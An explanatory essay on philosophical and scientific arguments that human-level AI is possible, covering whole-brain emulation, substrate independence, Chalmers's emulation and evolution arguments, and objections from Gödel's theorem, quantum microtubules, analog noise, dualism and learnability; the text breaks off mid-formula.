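# Arguments that human-level AI is achievable: brain emulation, substrate independence and embodiment

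## What do these arguments claim?

Human-level AI is an artificial system at least as capable as an average human across the range of cognitive tasks. Whether such a system is possible is a separate question from whether anyone is close to building one, and it has its own literature, mostly in philosophy and neuroscience. Three arguments from that literature support the conclusion that engineering, data and computing power could remove every obstacle to building such a system.

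The *emulation argument* is that a brain is a machine, in the sense that its parts obey physical laws, and that a computer could in principle reproduce the workings of such a machine closely enough to behave as it does. A computer that did this for a human brain would therefore be a human-level AI.

*Substrate independence* is the claim that a mental process depends on how the parts of a system affect one another, not on what they are made of. If so, the same process could run on silicon instead of living cells, as long as the organisation stayed the same. The claim usually rests on functionalism, the view that a mental state is whatever plays a certain role.

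The *change-of-body argument* is that a person who moved into a different body, such as a robotic one, would still be intelligent, so intelligence does not depend on having a particular kind of body.

The emulation argument is the most important of the three, because a single counterexample refutes a claim of impossibility, and an emulated brain would be one. The argument doesn't require engineers to reach AI by copying brains. Substrate independence explains why an emulated brain would count as a counterexample. Without it, someone could grant that a computer can track every state of a brain and still hold that thinking needs living tissue. The change-of-body argument is a reply to the worry that a computer has no hands, eyes or stomach and so lacks something human thought relies on.

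In *After Life*, the roboticist Hans Moravec (1989) combines these ideas in a story about a robot surgeon who opens the skull of a conscious patient, scans the top few millimetres of brain and writes a program that models the tissue there. The surgeon adjusts the program until its signals nearly match those of the tissue. The patient can press a button, as often as they like, to replace the tissue's output with the program's. Once the patient is satisfied, the surgeon removes that layer and goes deeper. At the end the skull is empty, the old body dies, and the computer is put into a new body "of the style, color, and material of your choice". The story makes the idea vivid, but it is weaker as an argument than it looks, because Moravec simply tells the patient "You should experience no difference", which is what a doubter would dispute.

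### A short history

Ideas close to all three appear in the work of the British mathematician Alan Turing. In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950), Turing pointed out that Charles Babbage had designed a computer out of wheels and cards in the nineteenth century, and concluded that the use of electricity in both brains and modern computers "cannot be of theoretical importance". He also proposed teaching a machine as one teaches a child, and was not much concerned about whether it had legs or eyes. In his BBC lecture of 15 May 1951, *Can Digital Computers Think?*, he gave the emulation argument: if real brains are a sort of machine, a suitably programmed digital computer will behave like a brain. Moravec's *Mind Children* (1988), the book from which he adapted the surgeon's story, described the process in technical terms for a wide readership. In 1989 the computer scientist Ralph Merkle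 analysed what mapping a whole brain would take and predicted that a full map of its cellular connections was a few decades off. A workshop at Oxford in May 2007 led to the field's standard roadmap, Sandberg and Bostrom's *Whole Brain Emulation* (2008), which set out the scanning, image processing and computing that the project would need, along with the assumptions it relied on. The philosopher David Chalmers's *The Singularity* (2010) set out the emulation argument as numbered premises, so that anyone who rejects the conclusion has to say which premise is false.

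### Possible, buildable, conscious

Disputes about these arguments often go wrong because the two sides are answering different questions.

One question is whether human-level AI is possible in principle. Turing's lecture discusses an objection of this kind. The physicist Arthur Eddington had argued that quantum indeterminacy makes it impossible, even in theory, to predict what a brain will do. If that were true and relevant to intelligence, a larger computer would not help. Turing also said that imitating a brain would probably take a machine at least a hundred times as large as the Manchester computer of his day, but that was only a reason to build larger machines.

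Whether anyone can build such a system soon is a separate question. Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025), in *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, found that researchers had complete wiring maps of adult fruit fly brains, but that no method had yet recorded the individual signals of more than 90 per cent of the neurons in any animal at once. This makes emulation in the near future less likely, but does not affect whether it is possible in principle. The published emulation argument also allows for a long wait, since Chalmers defines "before long" as within centuries.

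The remaining question is whether the result would be conscious, meaning that it would have its own experiences. Suppose an emulation of an accountant does the accountant's job, and old friends who write to it cannot tell its replies from the original's. Sandberg and Bostrom treat that as one level of success and subjective experience as another, and they leave open how far achieving one would also achieve the other.

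### Two standards for "human-level"

The question about consciousness matters because "human-level" has two meanings. A system meets the performance standard if it can do what people can do. The other standard also requires a mind, so the system must understand what it is doing or feel something while doing it.

Turing thought the question "Can machines think?" was too vague to discuss and replaced it with a test of performance, a game in which an interrogator exchanges typed messages with a human and a machine and tries to tell which is which. He chose typed messages so that voice, looks and physical strength would not affect the result. The neurosurgeon Geoffrey Jefferson had already demanded more in a 1949 lecture, refusing to equate a machine with a brain until it could write a sonnet because of thoughts and emotions it felt. Turing answered that if only the inner feeling counts, nobody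 can know that anyone else thinks either, and that in practice people settle the matter by conversation.

Chalmers also adopts the performance standard, stipulating for the purposes of the argument that intelligence is measured entirely by behaviour and dispositions to behave. He does so because systems with apparently superintelligent outputs would transform the world whether or not they were conscious. The stipulation is fair, but it does not refute the philosopher John Searle, who can accept Chalmers's conclusion and still hold that even a perfect emulation of a brain might have no mind.

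The premises the emulation argument needs also depend on the choice of standard. In *Emulation Argument For Human-Level AI*, a short wiki entry, Fabiano says that perhaps the most debated premise is that an emulation could be conscious, or else that human intelligence does not require consciousness. The argument does not need this premise under the performance standard, because an emulation that behaves like a person already qualifies. Similarly, Sandberg and Bostrom think that an emulation good enough to do a human job requires no strong metaphysical assumptions. Only an emulation with the same kind of experiences as the original requires substrate independence, the further assumption that different physical materials can give rise to the same mental state.

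Below, "human-level" refers to performance unless the text says otherwise. Matching human performance is a more demanding test than Turing's game. Turing predicted that in the year 2000 an average interrogator would have no more than a 70 per cent chance of identifying the machine after five minutes. A system could meet that standard and still fail at most of what an average adult does at work. Turing also granted that the game might be unfair to a machine that thinks well but unlike a human.

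### Neurons, algorithms and universal computers

The brain cells that matter most in these debates are *neurons*, or nerve cells. A neuron receives signals through branching fibres called dendrites and sends signals out along another fibre, the axon. Each outgoing signal is a *spike*, an electrical pulse that lasts about a thousandth of a second. At the end of the axon, the spike reaches a *synapse*, a junction with another neuron, where it typically triggers the release of a chemical that makes the next neuron more or less likely to produce its own spike. Synapses differ in strength, and their strengths change with experience, so neuroscientists look there for much of what a brain has learned. Sandberg and Bostrom estimate that a human brain has at least 10<sup>14</sup>, or a hundred trillion, synaptic strengths.

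On the computing side, the basic concept is the *algorithm*. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Church-Turing Thesis* (1997) gives the classical definition under the name "effective method". An algorithm in this sense, such as long multiplication, is a finite list of exact instructions that produces the desired result in a finite number of steps, and that a person could carry out with pencil and paper without insight or ingenuity.

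In 1936 Turing described an imaginary device, now called a Turing machine, that carries out such instructions by reading and writing symbols on a tape according to a fixed table of rules. One version, the *universal computer*, can do the work of any other Turing machine by storing a description of that machine on its own tape and following it. Turing's 1950 paper gives a simple example of how one machine can imitate another. A wheel with three positions turns by a third of a turn every second unless a lever holds it still, and a lamp lights in one of the positions. Three wheel positions and two lever positions make six cases, so a table with six entries specifies everything the device does. A computer that stores the table can report when the lamp would light, without needing a wheel. The Manchester computer had about 2<sup>165,000</sup> possible states where the wheel had three, but the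 principle is the same. Any laptop is a universal computer, except that its memory is finite.

The *Church-Turing thesis*, which Turing and the American logician Alonzo Church reached independently in the mid-1930s, states that a Turing machine can carry out every algorithm that a human clerk could work through by rote with pencil and paper. It does not imply that a computer can imitate every machine or physical system, brains included, though people regularly read it that way. Searle, for example, once wrote that it "follows trivially" from Church's thesis that a digital computer can simulate the operations of the brain. He needed a claim about the laws of physics, that a universal Turing machine can simulate every finite physical system to any desired accuracy. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy counts that claim as an open question.

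Careful advocates of emulation assume more than the 1936 thesis. Sandberg and Bostrom base their argument on a separate "physical" version and list the computability of brain activity among their assumptions. Turing similarly said in 1951 that he was assuming calculation could in principle predict what a brain does, and that this assumption could reasonably be challenged.

The thesis also sets no limit on how much time or memory a computation may take. For example, one algorithm tests whether a formula of simple logic is true in every case by writing out a table of all the combinations of true and false. Each extra variable doubles the table, so a formula with a hundred variables needs more than 10<sup>30</sup> rows. A Turing machine can do this in principle, but this method would take far too long to be practical. A proof that brain activity is computable would, by itself, leave open whether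 it could be computed with a practical amount of time and memory.

### Simulation and emulation

Many writers use "simulation" and "emulation" interchangeably, but the emulation argument depends on the difference. A *simulation* matches a system's outputs without necessarily reproducing their internal causes. An *emulation* matches the outputs by reproducing those causes at some chosen level of detail. For example, one program might multiply numbers by working through long multiplication, and another by looking up the answers in an enormous table. The lookup program simulates a person doing long multiplication, while the one that works through the steps comes much closer to emulating one.

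Sandberg and Bostrom also give a formal version. Let x(t) be the state of a system at time t, I its input and O(t) its output, with

x(t+1) = f(I, x(t)) and O(t) = g(x(t)).

Here f is the rule that takes the system from one state to the next, and g is the rule that turns a state into visible behaviour. A model has its own state X(t) and its own rules F and G. It simulates the system if, starting from a matching state and receiving the same inputs, it gives the same outputs within some tolerance. It emulates the system if, in addition, F is the same rule as f, allowing for a one-to-one relabelling of the states.

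Zanichelli and colleagues illustrate the difference with a language model, a program that learns statistical patterns in text, trained on one person's diary. The model might imitate the writer's style and opinions convincingly. If asked about a childhood event that the diary leaves out, however, it would most likely make something up, whereas an emulation of the writer's brain would either recall the event or report that it could not. The diary contains far too little information to specify the brain that produced it. This doesn't rule out a human-level simulation, since the performance standard depends only on results. But copying the causes of behaviour adds a reason to expect the right behaviour in situations that nobody has tested.

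An emulation reproduces a brain only at some chosen level of detail. A program that emulates an old games console reproduces the contents of the console's memory and the operations of its processor, but ignores the currents in its circuits. Nobody yet knows which details of a brain can safely be ignored in the same way. An emulation also can't match its original exactly for long, because even a network of three neurons can be chaotic, meaning that tiny differences at the start grow into large ones. Sandberg and Bostrom therefore ask only that an emulation stay within the range of what the original might have done under the same noise. An emulated person could order tea where the original would have ordered coffee, provided that the original sometimes orders tea. Chalmers defines emulation even more loosely, as a simulation of the brain's internal processes detailed enough to replicate "approximate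 patterns" of its behaviour.

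## Does the possibility of copying a brain show that human-level AI is possible?

The best-known version of the emulation argument comes from a longer case that machines will one day far exceed human intelligence. Chalmers uses it to support the first step of that case, that there will be AI at least as intelligent as an average human. In outline, it runs:

1. The human brain is a machine.
2. Before long, people will be able to emulate that machine.
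3. If they emulate it, there will be AI.
4. So, absent defeaters, there will be AI before long.

This is a prediction, which is a stronger claim than that AI is possible. An argument for possibility would need only the premises that a computer could in principle emulate a brain and that the emulation would be AI. Chalmers's reasons support this modest version much better than they support the prediction.

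Every organ of the body seems to be a machine in the sense that its parts obey physical laws, and Chalmers sees no reason to make an exception for the brain. A machine in this sense, such as a liver, need not be digital, programmed or designed.

He then argues that a computer can simulate microphysical processes, the interactions of the smallest physical parts, to within any margin of error, however small, and that this is enough to emulate any machine. Chaos makes this harder but not impossible. If small errors in a chaotic system double every d seconds, an initial error e grows to about e × 2<sup>t/d</sup> after t seconds, so a simulation needs one more binary digit of initial precision for every extra d seconds it has to stay accurate. Where the physics is random, a simulation can match the probabilities of the possible outcomes, but not which outcome occurs.

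This reasoning depends on the claim about physics that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats as open. It also doesn't account for the computing power needed to simulate a brain particle by particle, which might be more than anyone could ever build. Chalmers bases his view of the timing on the record of technology instead. People keep getting better at understanding and simulating biological machines, and he sees no limit to that progress.

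Arkady Plotnitsky, a critic from cultural studies, objected that the brain might be too complex to emulate soon. In a 2012 reply to his commentators, Chalmers gave researchers until the end of this century to simulate individual cells, their connections and how those connections change. He added a second century for anything else in the brain that matters to intelligent behaviour, and a third for the body and its surroundings. He called these "seat-of-the-pants estimates". People also wouldn't need to understand the brain first. Sandberg (2013), in *Feasibility of whole brain emulation*, describes the aim as copying biological intelligence "without necessarily understanding it", and Chalmers expects that theory could come later, once researchers had an emulation to experiment on.

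Mandelbaum (2022), a sceptic about brain emulation, accepts in *Everything and More* that nothing rules it out in advance unless the mind lies outside the physical world. His doubts concern how much detail an emulation would need. If it had to match the brain molecule for molecule, he argues, it would involve far too much information to be feasible in the short term, which for him includes 2064, the year by which Sandberg gave emulation a 50 per cent chance. The argument from microphysics therefore can't support an early date, because it shows that emulation is possible at the level of detail where it is least practical.

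*Defeaters* are things that stop intelligent systems from using their capacity to create other intelligent systems. Chalmers mentions disasters, lack of interest and active prevention. If anything that prevents AI counted as a defeater, his conclusion that there will be AI if there are no defeaters would be trivially true. Resource limitations are a borderline case. A shortage of computing power might stop people from using their capacity to emulate a brain, or it might show that they never had the capacity. In his 2012 reply, Chalmers lists resource limitations among the defeaters. On that reading, the conclusion could be true even if nobody ever had the resources to emulate a brain.

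### Measuring intelligence by behaviour

Chalmers defines emulation as including human-like behaviour and measures intelligence by behaviour, so an emulation would be AI almost by definition. His measure includes dispositions to behave, which cover what a system would do in situations that never arise. A recording that happened to contain the right answers to one examiner's questions would not count as intelligent, because it could not answer any others.

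The measure doesn't cover whether an emulation would have an inner life, so it can't settle whether switching one off would harm anyone, or whether a person would survive having their brain copied and destroyed.

Some of the 2012 commentators thought that intelligence was more than information processing. Chalmers answered that they could equate intelligence with understanding and the argument would still hold. That answer needs more support, because the behavioural measure makes the emulation intelligent by definition but doesn't show that it understands anything, and Searle denies that it would. Chalmers has a separate argument against Searle.

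The word "approximate" in his definition of emulation causes another problem. A crude model that slept, woke and flinched like a person would replicate some approximate patterns of human behaviour without being intelligent. A looser standard is easier for engineers to meet but guarantees less, so the argument works only if a single standard is both achievable and strict enough to ensure human-level ability.

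Linssen and Koene (2025), in *Functional Tests Guide Complex “Fidelity“ Tradeoffs in Whole-Brain Emulation*, suggest judging an emulation by giving it a large battery of tests and comparing its scores with the original's. The tests would cover the firing statistics of its neurons as well as memory, planning, language and the recall of personal events. The scores should match, so an emulation of someone with dyslexia should also have dyslexia. The paper assumes that emulation is feasible and does not argue for it.

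Human-level AI doesn't require a faithful copy of a particular person. Linssen and Koene point out that if the reconstruction of a scanned brain missed some synapses, the emulation might lose memories, as a person with amnesia does. An emulation that had forgotten its childhood would be a poor copy of the person, but it might still reason, talk and learn as well as an average adult.

### Where the critics disagree

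Chalmers sorts his opponents by the claim they reject. The philosopher J. R. Lucas, who thinks a theorem of logic shows that people surpass any machine, denies that the brain is a machine. So do dualists who think nonphysical processes help drive behaviour. The physicist Roger Penrose and the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus deny that any computer could emulate human thought. Plotnitsky's worry about complexity and Mandelbaum's about detail also concern whether people will be able to emulate a brain. Searle and the philosopher Ned Block deny that an emulation would have to have a mind. The worry that a brain without a body would not be intelligent is also an objection to the step from emulation to AI.

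The conclusion does not depend on the first claim, that the brain is a machine. It would follow as long as people could emulate the brain and the result would be AI. The first claim makes it believable that the brain could be emulated, though Chalmers allows that nonphysical processes, if there were any, might also be possible to emulate.

He replies to Penrose and Dreyfus that an AI need not be a computer. If the brain exploits some exotic physical process, engineers could build a device that exploits it too. This reply still supports the conclusion that an artificial system could reach human level, but not the stronger claim that a computer program could.

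### What an existence argument leaves open

Proving that something can exist does not necessarily show how to make it. Moravec compared intelligence with flight. Birds, bats and insects showed that heavier-than-air flight was possible before people achieved it, but their existence didn't show when the first aeroplane would fly or whether its wings should flap.

AI researchers can therefore accept the emulation argument without expecting emulation to contribute to human-level AI. *Superintelligence Reading Group 3* summarises a survey in which Nick Bostrom and Vincent Müller asked which research approaches might contribute most to human-level machine intelligence. Forty-six per cent of participants at conferences on artificial general intelligence chose whole brain emulation, but none of the hundred most cited authors in AI did. Because the question was about which approaches might contribute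 most, the second result is not evidence that emulation is impossible.

An emulation can diverge from its original and still be just as competent. Suppose researchers emulate a doctor's brain, save its state and start two runs from that state, giving both the notes of the same feverish patient. Real neurons are noisy, so the program adds small random disturbances, which differ between the runs. Within a fraction of a second, a neuron close to its threshold fires in run A but not in run B. The extra spike changes when other neurons fire, and soon the two brains differ in many small ways. The doctor in run A starts by asking whether the patient has been abroad, while the doctor in run B starts with questions about medicines and asks about travel five questions later, but both order a malaria test.

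Neither run has made a mistake. The doctor's own brain is noisy too, so the doctor might have asked the questions in either order. Both runs started with the same synaptic strengths, and therefore the same medical knowledge and habits of reasoning, which one spike barely changes. Across a thousand patients, they would miss different cases but about the same number. A reasonable test of an emulation is whether it differs from the original much more than the original varies from day to day. After several years, the two runs would have treated different patients and learned different things, but both would still be competent doctors.

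Some divergence does indicate a fault. Linssen and Koene note that if a simulation's time steps are too large, its neurons can fire in artificial synchrony, an effect that fades as the steps get smaller. An emulated doctor with a serious fault of this kind would get worse at medicine, but it might take many patients to distinguish the decline from harmless variation.

### The argument from evolution

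Chalmers also argues for this conclusion from evolution. Evolution produced human-level intelligence, and if evolution could produce it, then people can produce AI before long. Evolution works without foresight, so engineers, who have foresight, should be able to do it much faster. He suggests adding that evolution produced intelligence "mechanically and nonmiraculously".

Shulman and Bostrom (2012), in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?*, identify the hidden assumption that intelligence was not extraordinarily hard to evolve. Even if intelligence evolved on only one in 10<sup>1000</sup> planets with life, anyone able to ask how hard it was to evolve would find that it had evolved on their own planet, just as they would if it evolved almost everywhere. So the fact that humans evolved doesn't show that evolving intelligence is easy.

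One reply uses the *self-indication assumption*, the principle that one should treat one's own existence as a reason to favour hypotheses on which many observers exist. If someone starts out equally confident that intelligence is easy to evolve and that it is that rare, the principle makes the first hypothesis about 10<sup>1000</sup> times as likely as the second. Chalmers is fairly sympathetic to the principle. But it would outweigh almost any biological evidence, and Shulman and Bostrom acknowledge that some people will object to drawing such strong conclusions from so little.

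Biology supports a more modest reply. Observers are bound to find intelligence in their own ancestry, but not in other branches of life. The last common ancestor of humans and octopuses lived at least 560 million years ago and was a tiny wormlike creature with a very primitive nervous system. Octopuses still evolved memory and tool use, and crows and elephants separately evolved impressive abilities. This suggests that fairly clever animals can evolve from ones with simple nervous systems without extraordinary luck. It is weaker evidence about how nervous systems began, since they evolved only once, or about the step from crow-level to human-level intelligence.

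The timing of human evolution gives some further evidence. Suppose intelligence requires n hard steps in sequence, each unlikely to happen while the planet is habitable. Among planets where every step does happen, the chance that the last one comes within the first fraction f of the habitable period is about f<sup>n</sup>. Earth is roughly four-fifths of the way through its habitable period. With seven hard steps, the chance of finishing this early is 0.8<sup>7</sup>, or 21 per cent, and with thirty it is about 0.1 per cent. This is strong evidence against dozens of hard steps but weak evidence against seven. The calculation also doesn't rule out that intelligence needed rare luck, because a single step could be astronomically improbable.

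Another objection is that repeating evolution's search may take too much computing. Shulman and Bostrom estimate that the world's animals have about 10<sup>25</sup> neurons in total. Simulating that many neurons over a billion years of evolution, in one year, would take between 10<sup>31</sup> and 10<sup>44</sup> operations per second, depending on how detailed the neuron models are. (Their figures for the simplest models put the lower end nearer 10<sup>34</sup>.) The fastest supercomputer of the time performed 10<sup>16</sup> operations per second. At the rate they cite, a tenfold improvement every 6.7 years, a century of progress would multiply that by about 10<sup>15</sup>, to about 10<sup>31</sup>, which is not enough for most of the range.

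Engineers could skip much of this work. They have electricity, so they don't need to evolve a metabolism, and they could select for intelligence directly, whereas much of natural selection acted on traits such as resistance to parasites. Shulman and Bostrom think this could reduce the work by 5, 10 or 25 orders of magnitude and see no good way to tell which. That uncertainty makes rerunning evolution an unreliable basis for a forecast, although engineers might still find intelligence through a different kind of search.

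Neither objection applies to the emulation argument. Even if the human brain evolved only through extreme luck, it now exists, and people who copy it don't have to repeat the search that produced it. In his 2012 reply, Chalmers gave the evolutionary argument a secondary role for reasons like these. That argument still supports the modest claim about possibility, because if evolution was purely physical, at least one process with no intelligence behind it has produced human intelligence.

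### Why a copy stops at human level

Improving an emulation of a brain makes it more like that brain, not more intelligent, just as a better recording of a pianist doesn't improve the playing. Chalmers calls a method *extendible* if people can easily improve it to produce more intelligent systems. Machine learning is probably extendible, since researchers who had reached human level with it could improve the learning algorithm or train for longer. Emulation is not extendible, and neither is ordinary human reproduction.

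Emulation could still help people build AI that exceeds human level. They might run emulated brains faster or in large groups, modify them, or study them to learn how intelligence works. Chalmers does not count extra speed alone as extra intelligence, but he grants that enough speed would have similar effects. His 2012 example is a being that achieves in a second what hundreds of geniuses on the Manhattan Project achieved in five years. All of these routes involve more than copying a brain, so an argument for AI beyond human level needs a further premise.

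### The 2010 forecast

Separately from his argument, Chalmers wrote in 2010 that he would be surprised to see human-level AI within three decades, but he put the chance of it before 2100 at over one-half. He thought the main bottleneck was software and that nobody had come close to finding the right algorithms. He doubted that programming an AI directly would succeed, but left open emulation, artificial evolution and machine learning.

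Progress since then has been faster than Chalmers expected. By late 2026, a little over halfway through those three decades, machine learning has produced systems that outperform most people at a great deal of intellectual work, and human-level AI before 2040 would no longer be very surprising. Some of the bolder forecasts he listed have failed, including I. J. Good's prediction of an ultraintelligent machine by 2000. But the inventor Ray Kurzweil's date for human-level AI, 2030, looks far more plausible than it did in 2010. Chalmers distrusted that date because it depended on estimates of when people could emulate a whole brain, and most neuroscientists seemed to find those estimates too optimistic. Emulation is still a long way off, but the progress has come from machine learning instead.

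## Could the brain do something that no computer can?

Some philosophers and physicists think the brain does something no program could reproduce, however much data and computing power engineers had. If they are right, the emulation argument fails, at least for digital computers. But an objection would show that human-level AI is impossible only if it covered every device people could build.

### The argument from Gödel's theorem

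A formal system is a set of axioms together with rules for deriving theorems from them, exact enough for a computer to apply. It is consistent if it never proves both a statement and its negation. In 1931 the logician Kurt Gödel proved that every consistent formal system that includes basic arithmetic fails to prove some true statement of arithmetic. For any such system F, he showed how to construct a sentence G that is true exactly if F does not prove G. If F proved G, it would also prove that a proof of G exists. That amounts to the negation of G, so F would be inconsistent. Therefore, if F is consistent, it does not prove G, and G is true.

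Lucas argued in 1961 that this theorem separates minds from machines, and Penrose developed the argument in books published in 1989 and 1994. Applied to a mathematician called Ann, it runs:

1. Suppose that a computer program could reproduce all of Ann's mathematical ability. Then there is a formal system F that proves exactly the statements of arithmetic that Ann can establish.
2. Ann can know that F is consistent.
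3. If F is consistent, its Gödel sentence G is true and F does not prove it.
4. Ann can follow this reasoning, so she can establish that G is true.
5. Ann can therefore establish something that F does not prove, which contradicts step 1.
6. So no program could reproduce all of Ann's mathematical ability.

Most critics, starting with the philosopher Hilary Putnam in 1960, reject step 2. Gödel's proof shows only that G is true *if* F is consistent. F can also prove that conditional statement, so Ann has no advantage until she knows that F is consistent. She might reasonably be confident of this for a few axioms she understands. But F has to capture everything she could ever prove, and it might be as long and hard to understand as a wiring diagram of her brain. Even experts are sometimes wrong about short lists of axioms. Gottlob Frege spent years deriving arithmetic from what he took to be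 laws of logic, and in 1902 Bertrand Russell showed him that they led to a contradiction. Gödel accepted that a machine might match human mathematical intuition, provided nobody could prove that it did.

Penrose replied that mathematicians make mistakes but can correct them, and that they can see that their most careful methods lead only to truths. Chalmers, who answered Penrose separately in 1995, argued that this last assumption leads to a contradiction by itself. Suppose Ann knows that everything she can establish is true, and consider the sentence "Ann can never establish this sentence". If she could establish it, it would be false, which she knows is impossible. So it must be true, and she has just established it. The contradiction arises without any assumption that Ann is a machine, so it can't be evidence that she isn't one.

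The argument also has little to do with human-level AI as defined here, since the average adult has never established the truth of a Gödel sentence. And a program doesn't have to stick to what it can prove. It can guess, make mistakes and revise its opinions, as Ann does.

Even if the argument worked, it would rule out only systems that follow an algorithm, so Chalmers's reply about exotic physical processes would still apply. Lucas allowed that people might one day build something complex enough to have a mind, though he would no longer have called it a machine. Dreyfus's objection is narrower still. As Chalmers notes, Dreyfus denied that the brain follows rules for manipulating symbols but allowed that it might work like an artificial neural network. Digital computers now routinely run such networks.

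### Quantum processes in brain cells

Penrose's conclusion requires some physical process that a computer can't simulate. Standard quantum mechanics doesn't provide one. An ordinary computer can calculate how a small quantum system will behave, and for larger systems the usual obstacle is time, because the work can grow exponentially with the number of particles. Penrose therefore proposed new physics, in which gravity makes a quantum *superposition* (a combination of several states at once) collapse into a single state in a way that no algorithm can predict.

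The anaesthetist Stuart Hameroff suggested that this might happen in *microtubules*, protein tubes about 25 nanometres wide that give neurons and other cells their shape and carry materials around inside them. In Penrose and Hameroff's theory, superpositions in the microtubules of many neurons last long enough to influence when those neurons fire, and the collapse of these superpositions produces moments of consciousness.

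The main physical objection is that brains are warm and wet. Every collision with a nearby molecule disturbs a superposition, and the resulting loss of quantum behaviour is called *decoherence*. In 2000 the physicist Max Tegmark estimated that a superposition of a neuron firing and not firing would last about 10<sup>-20</sup> seconds, and one in a microtubule about 10<sup>-13</sup> seconds. The processes that neuroscientists associate with thought take between a thousandth and a tenth of a second, so by his estimate even the microtubule superposition would vanish at least ten billion times too quickly to affect them.

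Hameroff and the physicists Scott Hagan and Jack Tuszyński replied in 2002 that Tegmark had assumed the two superposed states were about 24 nanometres apart, whereas their theory involves a much smaller separation, about the size of an atomic nucleus. With this and other corrections, they calculated that the superposition would last 10<sup>-5</sup> to 10<sup>-4</sup> seconds, and they argued that ordered water and gel around the microtubules could extend this further. The reply shows that Tegmark's figure depends on details of the model, but not that such superpositions occur in living neurons. The longest times also depend on protective effects that nobody has demonstrated there.

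More recent experiments have tested whether microtubules are involved in consciousness. In 2024 Michael Wiest's laboratory at Wellesley College gave rats a drug that binds to microtubules and stabilises them, then exposed the rats to an anaesthetic gas. The treated rats took about a minute longer to lose consciousness, judged by when they could no longer turn themselves upright. Wiest argued in 2025 that results like this support the quantum theory. They do suggest that the anaesthetic acts partly through microtubules, but the drug could also affect neurons in ordinary chemical ways. Such results are not evidence about whether a computer could simulate the process, which is what matters for the emulation argument.

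If Penrose and Hameroff are right, digital computers could not emulate a brain exactly. But their theory does not rule out other artificial systems, such as a device that contains microtubules or something that works like them.

### Analog signals, noise and chaos

A digital computer works with a limited set of separate values, while many quantities in the brain vary continuously. Shores (2011) gives several examples in *Misbehaving Machines*. A spike is all or nothing, but the interval between two spikes can take any value. The strength of a synapse and the threshold at which a neuron fires also vary continuously, and the brain learns partly by adjusting them.

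The computer scientist Hava Siegelmann makes the most ambitious form of the objection, arguing that an analog system can compute things that no digital computer can. In theory she is right. A number with infinitely many digits could encode the answers to infinitely many questions, including ones that no algorithm can answer, and a network that stored the number exactly could read off the answers one at a time.

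Random disturbances, or *noise*, prevent this. Suppose, for illustration, that a neuron's voltage can take any value in a 100-millivolt range and that noise typically shifts it by 1 millivolt. Then only about the first two digits of the voltage carry usable information, because noise scrambles the rest. A program that stores the voltage in steps of 0.01 millivolts needs 10,000 levels, which fit into 14 binary digits. Its rounding error is at most 0.005 millivolts, a two-hundredth of the typical disturbance. If the rounding errors behave like a little extra noise, they increase the total noise by about 0.0004 per cent. The standard number format on a modern computer has 53 binary digits of precision, so the error could be far smaller.

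The objection still fails when chaos is taken into account, because chaos magnifies the rounding error and the noise by the same factor. If both double five times, the rounding error grows from 0.005 to 0.16 millivolts, while the noise grows from 1 to 32 millivolts. So the rounding error adds almost nothing to the divergence that noise already causes, such as the divergence between the two runs of the emulated doctor.

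Shores responds to this argument from noise by arguing that noise is useful. Noise can help a neural network learn, because errors lead it to try settings it would otherwise have missed. Varying responses to the same stimulus may also help the brain judge how uncertain it is. Shores concludes that a digital imitation of noise might be inadequate, because analog noise offers infinitely many alternatives. But the benefits he describes are reasons to include noise in an emulation, which a computer can do. If a neuron can't respond to voltage differences as small as a hundredth of a millivolt, it gains nothing from the infinitely many values within so small a range.

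Computers usually produce random-looking numbers by a fixed procedure that eventually repeats itself, but this is unlikely to matter for brain emulation. An emulation that used a thousand random numbers per second for each of 10<sup>14</sup> synapses would use about 3 × 10<sup>26</sup> in a century. The Mersenne Twister, a widely used generator, repeats only after 2<sup>19,937</sup> − 1 numbers. An emulation could also get its random numbers from a physical source of noise connected to the computer.

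Shores's last suggestion is that the brain's randomness may be "wild" in the mathematician Benoit Mandelbrot's sense. In wild randomness, extreme events happen far more often than a bell curve would predict, and each event can affect others long afterwards, as in stock market crashes. A program doesn't have to predict these events, which would be hard. It can generate noise with the same frequent extremes and long-lasting effects if researchers have measured how the brain's noise behaves. Shores compares the problem to copying a slot machine. A good copy pays out at the same odds as the original, but not in the same sequence. He worries that an emulated person might diverge enough from the original to become someone else. That matters to people who hope to survive by being copied, but it doesn't affect the case for human-level AI.

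If digital precision somehow did prove inadequate, engineers could build the emulation from analog components, so the objection would apply only to digital computers.

### Non-physical causes of behaviour

Chalmers thinks the most important remaining objection is that something non-physical affects what the brain does. In the traditional version of this view, which goes back to Descartes, the mind is separate from the body and influences it. If the mind made some neurons fire that would not have fired through physics alone, an emulation based on the brain's physical workings would get those neurons wrong. It would then behave differently from a person, perhaps exactly where judgement or creativity mattered.

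In a more recent version, the brain produces the mind. Shores describes the view of the philosopher William Hasker, who compares the mind to a magnetic field. A magnet produces a field when enough of its iron is aligned in the right way, and the field then acts on things around it, including the magnet. Hasker thinks the right arrangement of neurons similarly generates a mind, which then affects the neurons.

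Neither version rules out emulation unless the mind's influence cannot be modeled. If that influence followed regular laws, researchers could in principle measure its effects and include them in the program, just as an engineer can calculate a magnet's effect on a compass without putting a magnet in the computer. If it followed no laws, not even laws of probability, no program could reproduce it.

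Chalmers accepts that human-level AI might be impossible if human intelligence depended on a non-physical process that people could neither model nor bring about. This is the only objection in this group that could rule out every artificial system. Even so, such a process would not necessarily make human-level AI impossible. On Hasker's view, a device with the right physical arrangement might generate a mind of its own. Turing made a similar point to religious critics in 1950, when he suggested that God could give a soul to a machine.

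The evidence for non-physical influences on behaviour is weak. Chalmers is sympathetic to the idea that consciousness is non-physical, but he sees little evidence that it affects behaviour in a way that nobody could emulate. If such effects exist, neuroscientists should find neurons whose firing has no adequate physical explanation. They have found nothing that requires a non-physical explanation, but they can't yet trace every cause of every spike in a human brain, and Chalmers does not regard the matter as entirely settled.

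### Is human-like AI too hard to learn?

Another objection accepts that human cognition is a form of computation, so a computer with the right program could have human-like cognition, but denies that anyone could find that program in a reasonable time. In *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024) present this as a mathematical theorem. They use it to dispute the claim that machine learning will inevitably produce such a program soon.

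They imagine an engineer, Dr Ingenia, who works under ideal conditions. She can collect as many examples as she likes of situations and of what people do in them. The examples contain no errors and no bias, and she can use any learning method, including ones that nobody has invented yet. She has to find a program, no longer than some limit K, that behaves like a person slightly more often than chance. In symbols, the program A must satisfy

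Pr[A(s) ∈ B<sub>s</sub>] ≥ |B<sub>s</sub>|/|B| + ε(n).

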